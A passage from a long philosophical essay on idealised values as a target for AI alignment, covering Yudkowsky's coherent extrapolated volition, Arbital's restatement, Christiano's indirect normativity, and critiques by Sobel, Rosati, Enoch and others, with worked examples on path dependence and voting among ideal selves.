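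Yudkowsky did not expect CEV to run the world permanently. He wanted the starting procedure to be good enough to work out what procedure we would want instead. In its most general form, the instruction to the AI is "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The result might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature, or something unrelated to extrapolating wishes. If the extrapolation showed that people would want nobody to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down.

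Yudkowsky's reason is that the programmers will have made mistakes they can't see. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Even many abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. If the Americans of 1800 had written their values permanently into a powerful machine, later generations couldn't have corrected those values. He assumes our descendants would be just as dismayed by something we consider normal.

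One correspondent worried that a majority of extrapolated wishes might override a right that should be inviolable. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. The AI can learn of inviolable rights only from human minds, so he would let humanity's extrapolated wishes determine whether there would be a bill of rights, and he expected there would be.

He starts with everyone's wishes together, rather than each person's separately, for a similar reason. Humanity could decide collectively to let each person's volition govern that person's life. But if the programmers began with separate volitions, they would have to set the rules for how these interact, and nobody could later change those rules. He also worries that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old baby's mind might turn the baby into something its parents would grieve over, because the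 baby has no wish to become an adult human.

The proposal puts a lot of trust in the majority. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to adjust the procedure to prevent this, because programmers who keep adjusting it until they like the answer have put themselves in charge. The programmers may switch the AI off, or ask a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and only approve or reject it. He would also let them try again with a different starting group, but thinks they should have at most three attempts.

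If human wishes prove too chaotic, the AI must not guess. It should leave the question pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or carry out a controlled shutdown, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. He would allow a brief search for a reasonable definition of "want" that gives a coherent answer, varying how far the AI extrapolates and the order in which it applies the changes, but he forbids forcing agreement where none exists. This safeguard works only if the AI can recognise when wishes are too chaotic. An AI with a poor model of people might find agreement that isn't there and so have no reason to stop.

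### The later restatement

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on an online reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, restates the proposal more plainly. The AI would do what most existing people would predictably agree on if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The page includes nothing equivalent to growing up farther together. It also concedes that better self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, the same question Fred's hatred raised.

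In 2004 CEV was a plan for the first superintelligence. The largest change since then is that Arbital reserves it for a later one and recommends that the first advanced AI be a "Task AGI", a generally capable system that carries out limited jobs. CEV would be harder to make safe because it is an open-ended mission for an AI acting on its own, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and full of value judgements. Paul Christiano's 2012 procedure, one attempt to be more exact, relies on a person deliberating at enormous length in a simulated setting.

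CEV is still useful in the meantime, because rival groups might agree on it before anyone knows what it would recommend. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but they could agree to build one that weighs the evidence properly and reaches its own conclusion. The comparison is less reassuring for values, since the scientists both believe there is one correct mass to find. Arbital says it is unlikely that all humans have the same underlying moral questions, so two people may expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. The argument for agreeing on CEV anyway is that neither could persuade everyone else to prefer one person's extrapolated wishes to a procedure that includes everyone's.

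The page also discusses circular preferences, like those of the traveller with the three cities. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. Or it could let them choose their own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Helping someone doesn't always require a consistent ranking of everything they might want.

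Yudkowsky was less confident in a note he added in 2023. Arbital had suggested combining people's wishes through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain over decisions, so that a small group could concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. Vegans, for example, might protect animals even if most people didn't care about animals. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rule gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

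Suppose that a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiation fails, that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If any other dictator would create a heaven worth 1 to each person, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from a failed negotiation. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand control of nearly all resources in return for leaving everyone else alone. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try.

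### Minimum standards instead of extrapolation

Two papers from 2026 keep some of Yudkowsky's aims but drop the extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to hold AI systems to minimum standards that people can check now. The system should try to solve the user's problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Cultures and individuals may differ on everything these standards leave open.

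Each standard can be tested without relying on people's approval. Developers can score a system's forecasts against what happens, and a business plan by whether it produces a working business. They can compare the confidence a system expresses with the probabilities inside the model. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that a system should not undermine the predictable and even-handed application of rules, for instance by helping someone pay a bribe. They point out that developers already override human preferences in this way. People say they want accurate answers but often reward agreement, and systems trained on their approval learn to flatter them.

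Kazeev and Phan object that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a right answer is what humanity would want, and nobody can apply that test without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They also note that "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence. They disagree with CEV most sharply over kindly lies. For example, a doctor who exaggerates how well a treatment works may get more patients to take it. An AI following CEV would tell such lies if idealised humanity approved of them, but Kazeev and Phan would forbid them whatever idealised humanity wanted.

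A defender of CEV can warn, as Arbital does to those who want to build in liberal democratic values, that a machine might hold people forever to a hasty definition they would have revised after more discussion. Kazeev and Phan also want to avoid this, and they propose publishing the standards in numbered versions and letting affected communities challenge them. But someone must then decide which challenges succeed, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what people would want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe the standards as what humans aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter.

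The minimum standards have a clear advantage for today's systems, because developers can test a forecast this year but not a claim about what humanity would want after centuries of reflection. Arbital's advice to leave CEV for a later AI is compatible with this. The standards offer much less guidance on what an extremely powerful AI should do with the future, because an accurate, honest and law-abiding system could serve many goals.

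### Doing without an endpoint

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI developers should aim to help people flourish as well as to prevent harm. They describe CEV as a precursor, but don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Aristotle thought that people flourish through virtuous activity, while Buddhist traditions look to liberation from craving. What helps people flourish may also differ between childhood and adulthood, or between poverty and abundance. *Positive Alignment* therefore leaves individuals and communities to decide what their AI systems should promote. Someone might authorise an AI to hold them to their long-term goals, and could choose a different system later. Fred could ask such an AI for help with his hatred, but it would need his actual request, whereas Yudkowsky's AI could rely on a prediction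 of what he would want.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human values do not define a unique, static target for an AI to aim at. One difficulty is that the target may change even after people have settled on one.

Yudkowsky has replied to worries of this kind that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. He did not use the word to promise that the wishes would agree. Where reflection could lead to several stable outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. Arbital gives the example of an AI which finds that nearly everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips but that people disagree about pizza toppings. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If it found no agreement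 even about the paperclips, the designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

This is a good answer to the objection that CEV requires a single endpoint, and it brings the proposal closer to what Laukkonen and colleagues want. It also means CEV might settle very little. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want it to provide emergency first aid and leave the rest of the future to them. Keeping options open is easy with pizza toppings because one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. But if extrapolated humanity remained divided over whether to farm animals, an AI that waited for agreement would let the farming continue.

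## The case against giving an idealised self authority

Railton's informed adviser and Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity both depend on the assumptions that there is a fact about what an idealised version of a person would want and that this fact should carry weight for the actual person. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

### No single view of every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, fifteen years before he defended idealisation against Enoch. His argument has three premises:

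1. An informed self can speak for a person only if it can accurately compare the lives that person might lead.
2. To judge some of these lives accurately, it would have to live them.
3. Living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.

If all three are true, no single self can make the comparison. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, and an informed self should know what each would be like, but once it has had one, none of the others can be a first kiss. Whole lives raise the same difficulty. A woman might enter a convent at eighteen and live there contentedly, or she might spend twenty years reporting on wars. An informed self that had already lived the reporter's life could move into the convent, but it wouldn't be living the life of someone who had never seen a war.

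Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. The informed self lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and gets every memory back at the end. He argues that this also fails, because suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. The nun's contentment may have depended on not knowing what else was possible. A self that remembers her years in the convent alongside thousands of other lives might find those years stifling, though she never did. The process might also drive the informed self mad. We could insist that it stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual woman to speak for her would go mad.

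Sobel has two more objections, which apply even if amnesia works. First, the informed self's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed selves, whose advice may conflict. It would be arbitrary to listen only to the one that exists at one particular time. Second, an informed self might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. It might see her life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and the contrast could lead it to misjudge a good life.

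Murphy quotes Sobel's general diagnosis that people value things as they do partly because of the limitations that idealising removes. For example, a woman who has time for only one career has to commit to it, and much of what she values in her work may come from that commitment. A being that has had every career might not understand why she cares so much.

It is doubtful that someone must live a life to judge it. Nobody needs to try both to know that a day with a good book is better than a day in a burning building. Sobel needs only some pairs of lives that nobody can compare from outside, and the convent and the war reporting may be such a pair. But a defender of informed-desire accounts can then reply that neither life is better for the woman. A theory of well-being is wrong to leave two lives unranked only if there is a fact about which is better. In 2009 Sobel admitted that he had not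 answered all these criticisms but still thought informed-desire accounts "the most plausible account on the table".

### Good enough for a machine

The demand for accuracy also matters less to someone who only wants practical guidance. In 2013 crazy88, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, and a co-author asked whether Sobel's objections defeat CEV. They pointed out that Sobel was attacking a definition of a person's good, which has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates someone's wishes to find out what is good for them can be useful without being perfect.

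They suggest a version of Bostrom's parliament whose members are all versions of one person. The AI would simulate many versions of her, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with each other as members of the parliament. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia, and voting combines their views into a single decision. The two writers say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted.

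They admit several weaknesses. No member has the experience to compare its own life with all the others. If most paths lead to madness, choosing members at random would put the mad in charge. The simulated people might themselves matter morally. And the parliament doesn't prevent its members from looking down on the actual person's limited life. One possible remedy is to have them predict how happy she would be with each improvement, rather than judge her life. This seems sensible, but it makes her own reactions the standard, and the informed selves only help to forecast them.

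A comment under crazy88's essay compares extrapolating a person's wishes with playing chess. Nobody can calculate perfect play, but programmers can define it, and the definition lets them build programs that approximate it. The comparison fits the case of someone about to drink bleach that he mistakes for water, because he clearly wants water. It fits less well when someone is deciding which ultimate values to have. Chess programmers can agree on what counts as checkmate, but a person with conflicting desires about how to live may have no single standard for judging which life would be best.

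### An adviser without a character

Sobel argues that experiencing one life gets in the way of experiencing another. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a related problem about who would do the judging. She describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives, including the viewpoint one would have inside each of them. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains why she thinks nobody could have this view.

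Rosati doubts that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have any character of its own with which to prefer one. It is easy to imagine choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating either one leaves your tastes as they were. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing whether to develop certain feelings or suppress them. Normal people have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change its character to suit each.

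Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Actors give his reply some support. A good actor can play a saint one night and a murderer the next, understand both from the inside, and still know which he would rather be. But he prefers the saint because of the character he had before he played either part. An adviser like this would judge every life by the standards the person started with, which may be acceptable but isn't neutral between the person's possible lives.

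Rosati also argues that even if such an adviser existed, its wishes might have no authority. On her view, something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. Suppose a man freely tells his friends about their faults and has too little empathy to notice how much it hurts them. His informed self needs empathy to know what his frankness is like for them, and once it has that empathy, it wishes he would stop. The man himself may not care. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

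One reply, from Beaulieu (1997), is that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are part of what motivates them, so a full-information theory can take those ideals into account. If the frank man wants to be a good friend, his informed self can tell him that he is failing at something he cares about. But if he is proud of his frankness and thinks honesty is worth the hurt feelings it causes, his informed self may have nothing to appeal to.

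Norlin points out that both arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the person's options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only that the adviser know everything the person is capable of knowing. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This is close to the modest position that Fumagalli later defended.

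### Whether information explains the improvement

Full-information theories get much of their appeal from examples in which someone learns a fact and wants something better as a result. Loeb gives three in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). A thirsty man stops wanting what is in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher becomes less keen to be a lifeguard when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, Loeb writes, the fuller information "seems responsible for that progress".

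The examples can also be explained by what each person already wanted. The thirsty man wanted to stay alive, and the spectator presumably wanted the guilty person to hang. The information improves each person's particular want because it reveals a conflict with that existing aim.

In the lifeguard example, learning about the pay helps the philosopher if he cares about money. But suppose he has enough to live on and wanted the job so that he could spend his days by the sea. Hearing about the salary might still put him off, because people often give too much weight to a number they have just heard. He would have changed his mind after learning the same fact, but it is doubtful that his new preference would be better.

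So these examples support giving people information that bears on what they already care about. They give much less support to the claim that information improves people's ultimate aims when it changes them. Brandt's diner also had more facts than before, but dwelling on digestion left the diner unable to enjoy dinner parties.

### Enoch's dilemma

Enoch's comparison with the watch is part of a larger argument that defenders of idealisation face a dilemma. If attitudes make things good, it is natural to start with the attitudes people actually have, because what is good for someone should engage that person as they are. But this has absurd implications, for example that it is good for a woman to marry a sweetheart who will make her miserable, because she wants to. Idealised attitudes give better results, but the obvious reason to trust them is that they track the truth about value more accurately,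 and anyone who gives that reason concedes that attitudes don't make things good.

Defenders could justify idealising simply by saying that it gives the right answers. Enoch replies that many different theories could give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis suggested another defence, that idealising matches what people already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that ordinary people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them, and they want to judge that value more accurately.

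Enoch concedes more to philosophers who want to revise our ideas about value, accepting that his argument doesn't refute them. They can say that ordinary people are confused, and that desires formed with good information are the best replacement for the independent values people believe in. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, leading defenders of idealisation, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

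People who reject independent values also have a reason to want some idealisation. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers the view that an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, your moral judgement is already as good as it could be, so you can't make moral progress and have no reason to reflect. Most people would find this hard to believe. Enoch could reply that this shows only that we want a theory that leaves room for mistakes, and he has already said that giving the answers we want isn't enough.

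Sobel meant his ice-cream test to show that idealised attitudes can be accurate about what an option is like. He adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Giving more weight to informed desires therefore keeps the original idea, that it is good for people to get what they want, and takes more care over what they want. Advice that goes beyond someone's present desires need not feel alien either. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it, and visitors ask locals about restaurants without fear of acquiring foreign desires. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* responds to Sobel's reply.

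Sobel has a good answer for people who are wrong about what they are choosing. But the traveller with circular preferences may picture all three cities accurately, and the woman who wants her colleague to fail may know exactly what his failure would be like. We can't use accuracy to decide how to idealise people who already understand their options accurately.

A moral realist can avoid the dilemma, because on that view a calm and well-informed person may be better at finding out what is valuable. The realist still has to say which improvements make someone more reliable, and this is harder than with watches. We can check a watch against other clocks, but if two thoughtful people disagree about what is valuable, we have no separate instrument to check them against. Realism also makes the idealised self something like an expert witness, whose opinion is good evidence but doesn't make anything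 true. If the idealised self judged torture harmless, a realist could conclude that the idealising had gone wrong.

### Galaxy Joe

Someone who thinks an idealised self *makes* things good for a person has to say which idealised self they mean. This would be easy if human values were written down in one place, like the instruction "make paperclips" stored in a robot's file. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing the file, and be sure that its values hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need to idealise the robot to find out what it valued, because we could read the file. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods, and they often conflict. Idealising is supposed to turn this mixture into a definite set of values, so we can't simply require that it leave a person's values as they were.

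No human brain could hold all the information that might matter, so "full information" is a bigger change than it may sound. Suppose we enlarge the mind of an ordinary man called Joe until it can hold all this information, and his brain ends up the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to create a world of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in immensely complicated patterns, and he shows it to the original Joe. Galaxy Joe can't explain why this world is good, because Joe lacks the concepts. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe would rather create a meadow full of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

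Joe can understand the warning in two ways. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something wonderful that Joe is too limited to appreciate, or the enlargement may have turned him into an alien whose wishes have nothing to do with Joe. Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but that doesn't help him tell which is true, because he would agree in either case.

Knowing everything may not be enough to give galaxy Joe authority over what is good for Joe. If we enlarged an ant's brain until it knew everything, few people would think the resulting creature had authority over what was good for the ant. A defender might reply that Joe, unlike the ant, wants to understand more and would be pleased to learn some of what galaxy Joe knows. This difference is real, but it makes galaxy Joe's authority depend on what the present Joe wants, and Joe may not want to go that far.

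Under Yudkowsky's idea of distance, an AI would treat galaxy Joe with caution. It might let him veto some things but give him much less power to command. That limits the damage he could do if he is mistaken, but it does not explain why his wishes should count at all.

### Three ways to choose an idealisation

Suppose Joe refuses to follow galaxy Joe and asks for a better idealisation. There seem to be three ways to decide what "better" means, all of which have problems: by a standard that doesn't depend on Joe, by his present attitudes, or by the attitudes of an improved Joe.

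Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on Joe, because once he knows everything, he can't be missing a fact that would change his mind. But he may still be torn between loyalty to his family and fairness to strangers. If Hume was right that people can't derive what to want for its own sake from facts, Joe can't do so even with all of them. We would also have to decide which experiences Joe needs to count as fully informed, including whether he must read a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists.

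Any further requirement we add to the ideal, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a preference for simple principles, needs a justification that doesn't depend on Joe's attitudes. Scientists who prefer simple theories, for example, can defend this by saying that simple theories have often turned out to be true. If there are no independent truths about value, nobody can defend a preference for simple moral principles in the same way. People can then include simplicity in the ideal or leave it out according to whether they already like simple answers.

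The second approach is to let Joe decide. If he trusts calm reflection and wishes he were kinder, his ideal self will be calm and kind. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" is an example of this approach. But Joe's wishes about himself may also conflict. He might admire both a monk's discipline and a poet's openness, and not know which he would rather become. Asking him to choose by his preferred method of reflection would be like telling a club that disagrees about voting rules to settle it by a vote.

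Even if a person's wishes about himself are consistent, it isn't clear why they should overrule his other wishes. Suppose a gay man wants a relationship with a man but wishes he didn't, because his upbringing has taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men. Making him "more the person he wished he was" would remove the attraction and keep the shame. Giving priority to wishes about wishes seems more natural when a woman sadistically wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. But preferences about preferences are values like any others. People acquire them from parents, churches and friends, and they are just as open to dispute.

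Letting Joe decide also means he cannot choose the wrong procedure. Suppose he wants to fix all his beliefs at twenty and never hear evidence against them. His ideal self would then be permanently ignorant, and by this rule there would be nothing wrong with that. In practice, people do criticise their own methods of reflection. If a method Joe trusts implied that he should stop caring about his children, he would probably reject the method.

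The third approach has an improved Joe choose the procedure, on the grounds that a wiser Joe wouldn't choose ignorance. But we need a procedure to produce the improved Joe, and if he has to choose that one too, the approach is circular. We could instead require only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it, but almost any procedure can pass this test if it changes people thoroughly enough. After taking the pill that makes him love gravel, Fred approves of having taken it. A cult that trained Joe to value obedience above everything else would leave him grateful for the training.

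Adding checks has no natural stopping point. We might require ten copies of Joe to think for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving each step of their reasoning. But a hundred copies might find a mistake that ten missed, and someone could check the hundred. Someone making a decision can stop when more checking isn't worth the effort. It is harder to stop if the outcome is supposed to determine what is good for Joe, because any limit on the checking could change what is good for him.

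Yudkowsky's rounds of improvement avoid the circle by starting with the actual person, but Joe's present attitudes then strongly influence the first step. This would matter less if different first steps led to the same final values. How far people's values converge is partly an empirical question, but a simple calculation shows why more information alone might not make them converge.

### Two books in a different order

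Suppose Joe values tradition at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Book A praises tradition and moves any reader halfway from their current position to 1. Book B attacks tradition and moves any reader halfway to 0. These numbers are illustrative.

If Joe reads book A first, he moves from 0.5 to 0.75, and book B then takes him down to 0.375. If he reads B first, he falls to 0.25, and A then takes him up to 0.625. The reading order determines which side of the midpoint he ends up on, even if everything in both books is true. This is path dependence, where the same information and experiences lead to different values because they came in a different order.

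Rereading the books doesn't stop Joe's values from depending on which one he read last. If he keeps alternating between them, he settles into a cycle, at about 0.67 after A and about 0.33 after B. The order would not matter if each book moved every reader by a fixed amount. If A always added 0.2 and B always took away 0.1, Joe would end at 0.6 in either order. The order matters in the first version because each book's effect depends on where the reader already stands, as is often the case with real books and friendships.

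The same example shows that agreement can be misleading. If two readers start at 0.1 and 0.9 and both read A and then B, they end at 0.275 and 0.475, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. If they both read B first instead, they would end just as close together, but at 0.525 and 0.725. Their closer agreement comes from reading the same books in the same order, though someone who saw only the result might think they were both approaching the truth about tradition.

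Averaging the results of all possible orders would put Joe at 0.5, where he began, because his two results are 0.375 and 0.625. But giving every order equal weight is also a choice. We might think it better to read an introduction before its criticisms, and then we would have to decide which book was the introduction.

### Living with many ideal selves

Path dependence and unresolved conflicts suggest that one person may have many ideal selves. A woman might care about her health, her friends and above all the environment. One well-informed version of her becomes a marine biologist, another invests in clean energy, and a third sabotages power stations. All three may be consistent, and all develop from values she has now. A single ideal self that appreciated all these lives equally would have no way to choose between them. If no single self could do so, she has several ideal selves that disagree,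 and some would be horrified by others.

She might follow the ideal self most like her present one, because it would be easier to understand and its advice would be less likely to seem alien. But similarity is hard to measure, since one version might keep more of her values while another keeps the ones she feels most strongly. Similarity is also an odd thing to treat as decisive when the reason for idealising was that her present self might be badly mistaken.

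Another possibility is to let one person's ideal selves vote, but the outcome can then depend on the voting rule. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler, 2016) raises a similar problem for theories that base moral facts on the preferences of a community of ideal advisers. If the advisers can still disagree, these theories need a way to combine their preferences.

Suppose the woman has nine ideal selves. Four rank sabotage first, biology second and investing third. Three rank biology first, then investing, then sabotage, and the other two rank investing first, then biology, then sabotage. If each self votes only for its favourite, sabotage wins with four votes, although five of the nine rank it last. If each gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, biology wins with 12 points against 8 for sabotage and 7 for investing. Most people would find the second result more sensible,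 but we need a standard to call one voting rule better than another, and using the ideal selves to choose that standard would repeat the earlier circularity.

A more relaxed response is to accept that there is often no exact answer. We can't say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether biology or investing would be better for this woman, though some lives would clearly be worse for her than either. This is a fair reply to critics who demand a precise answer in every case. It is less helpful if the unclear cases include most of the decisions people find difficult, such as whether to have children or leave a religion.

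Idealisation may be more useful for ruling things out. Hardly any plausible improved versions of an ordinary person would want to torture cats or devote all their resources to collecting helium. If nearly all of them reject a plan, the actual person has good reason to drop it, even if those versions disagree about what to do instead. This fits Yudkowsky's view that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. We still need to know which versions to count as plausible. If we exclude every version that likes cruelty for that reason, we learn nothing new when the rest agree that cruelty is wrong.

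The most radical reply lets the actual person choose which of her ideal selves to follow, because she can't see the world as all of them do and she is the one who has to act. She might give one of them authority over her decisions, somewhat as people appoint a trustee. On this view, deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be. If she learned that ideal reflection would turn her into a tyrant, she could take this as a warning and refuse to become one.

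This fits how people often use imagined advisers. Someone might ask what she would think if she saw distant suffering as clearly as her own, and trust the answer because she can still understand the person giving it. She might trust it less the more the adviser resembled galaxy Joe. She can listen to several such advisers without believing that any of them determines what is good for her.

But if her choice of adviser can't be mistaken, the view loses much of what made idealisation attractive. Fred could pick a version of himself who still hates Steve. The man who wanted to stop learning at twenty could pick one who never reads another book. We could tell them they would regret their choice if they reflected differently, but they would be free to ignore that too. A defender can answer that someone has to make the final choice, and that deferring to an imagined self is also the actual person's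 choice. That is true, but it doesn't make every choice equally good, and most people who wonder what to value hope to do more than find out what they will pick.

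## The case for small steps that the person approves

Most people would trust a version of themselves who had slept well and had a month to think, even if they wouldn't trust one who was vastly more intelligent. Stepwise ratification builds on this by requiring the person's approval before each small change in their values. Nobody has to specify the right ideal self in advance or show that every route leads to the same values. If two people start out alike and end with different values, both may have changed acceptably, because acceptability depends on how they reached those values.

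Small steps can also lead to improvements that a person would refuse if offered all at once. A man who despises a neighbouring people might agree to buy bread at one of their bakeries because it is cheaper, then to chat with the baker about football, and a year later to go to the baker's daughter's wedding. Each step seems reasonable to him when he takes it. But a decent young man could join a violent gang in much the same way, by giving someone a lift, then looking after a package, then keeping watch outside a house.

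The effect of this rule depends on what people have to approve. The first man agreed only to buy bread, and he might have stopped if someone had told him that this would make him less contemptuous. If people need only approve what they do at each step, the rule permits the young man's slide into the gang. If they must also foresee and approve how the step will change their values, the young man is safer, but the first man probably stays contemptuous.

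### Christiano's reflecting person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal for an AI in terms of a person who thinks for a very long time. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises a proposal by Christiano in which the designers first make a mathematical model of one human brain. They then specify an environment in which this modelled person spends centuries reflecting on what is good, with vast computing resources. At the end the person produces a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The designers don't have to carry out these centuries of thought, because the utility function is well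 defined even if nobody computes it, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is well defined although nobody can count them. The hope is that an AI could at least estimate the function.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI adds knowledge to its model of Fred and removes hatred from it, but Yudkowsky left open how much hatred it should remove. In Christiano's procedure, Fred would enter the environment as he is and could decide whether to work on his hatred, how much of it to lose, and which questions to leave until he was wiser. But the designers still choose the environment, and centuries of thought could change Fred in ways he never approved. Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of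 controlling AI.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no idealised self has final authority over what a person should value. A commenter on the essay defends a more modest use of idealisation. The commenter appears to be Christiano, since Carlsmith's reply praises the commenter's 2012 post for sketching an idealisation process in detail. The commenter agrees that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" fails as a definition of goodness, but finds it a useful rule of thumb when people are too busy competing or fending off disaster to think properly. We may be able to imagine versions of ourselves without those pressures and trust them more than ourselves, including on how to idealise further. It would be a mistake to accept a process just because it approves of itself, so the commenter suggests "little baby steps each of which ratifies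 the next".

The commenter acknowledges that after a few steps have fixed the most obvious and urgent faults, people still face hard questions about which idealisations are best, and eventually about what is good. Early steps can also change who has power over later ones. In a group, the faction that improves itself first may come to dominate the rest, and the commenter thinks this problem matters for one person with conflicting desires too. Someone who admires both a monk's discipline and a poet's openness might begin by giving himself more self-control. He approves that step, but once he is more disciplined, he will probably care less about the poet's openness when he chooses the next one.

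### Changes that correct an error

Approval alone doesn't explain why a later view should be better than an earlier one. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), the philosopher Charles Taylor thought that practical reasoning compares one position with another and need not show that either is right absolutely. A later view is better if moving to it corrects an error or omission in the earlier one, for example by resolving a contradiction, clearing up a confusion, or taking account of something the earlier view ignored.

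Suppose a father believes in strict discipline and thinks he punishes his son according to what the boy has done. Then he notices that he punishes him mostly after bad days at work. He stops, and comes to value patience. To return to his old view, he would have to forget what he noticed or explain it away, so the change has a direction. The change in Fred when a pill makes him adore gravel has no such direction. He learns nothing he had missed about gravel or diamonds, and another pill could reverse the change just as easily.

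Taylor's test works best when the person's earlier self would recognise the mistake. The father already believed that punishment should depend on the boy's conduct, so he could see his mistake by his own standard. The test is less decisive when the new values determine what counts as an omission. A man who joins a strict religious order may say that he used to ignore God, and a man who leaves it may say that he used to ignore his doubts, so opposite changes can both be described as corrections.

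In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions that can recognise when a new value is a real improvement on an old one. They object to representing what people care about as a bare ranking of options. A woman who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. A ranking also leaves out the reasons for a change, so a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in taste.

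Their alternative is "thick models of value", which record how people's values are structured and why people hold them. They want these models to distinguish values that someone revised after reconsidering what is important, and would endorse on further deliberation, from values that drifted under pressure or manipulation. Such a model might record the father's belief about when punishment is fair, which we would need to know to see that he had corrected a mistake. But both of the religious men also have reasons to record, and someone still has to judge whose reasons identify a real error. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

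### Values that nobody can judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul described a problem for any rule that relies on approval in advance. People can know what some experiences are like only by having them, and some of these experiences also change what people care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A childless woman can't work out how much she would value being a parent by imagining it, because she has never had the right kind of experience. She can't simply rely on her present preferences either, because the child may change them.

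Smaller steps don't help much when a woman is deciding whether to have a child, because she can't become a parent gradually. She could look after her sister's baby for a weekend, but that wouldn't teach her what it is like to have her own. She could also ask parents, and nearly all of them might say they are glad they had children, but parenthood has already changed them. Paul suggests that she can choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what life as a parent would be like. If she does, she has approved of finding out, but not necessarily of the values she will end up with.

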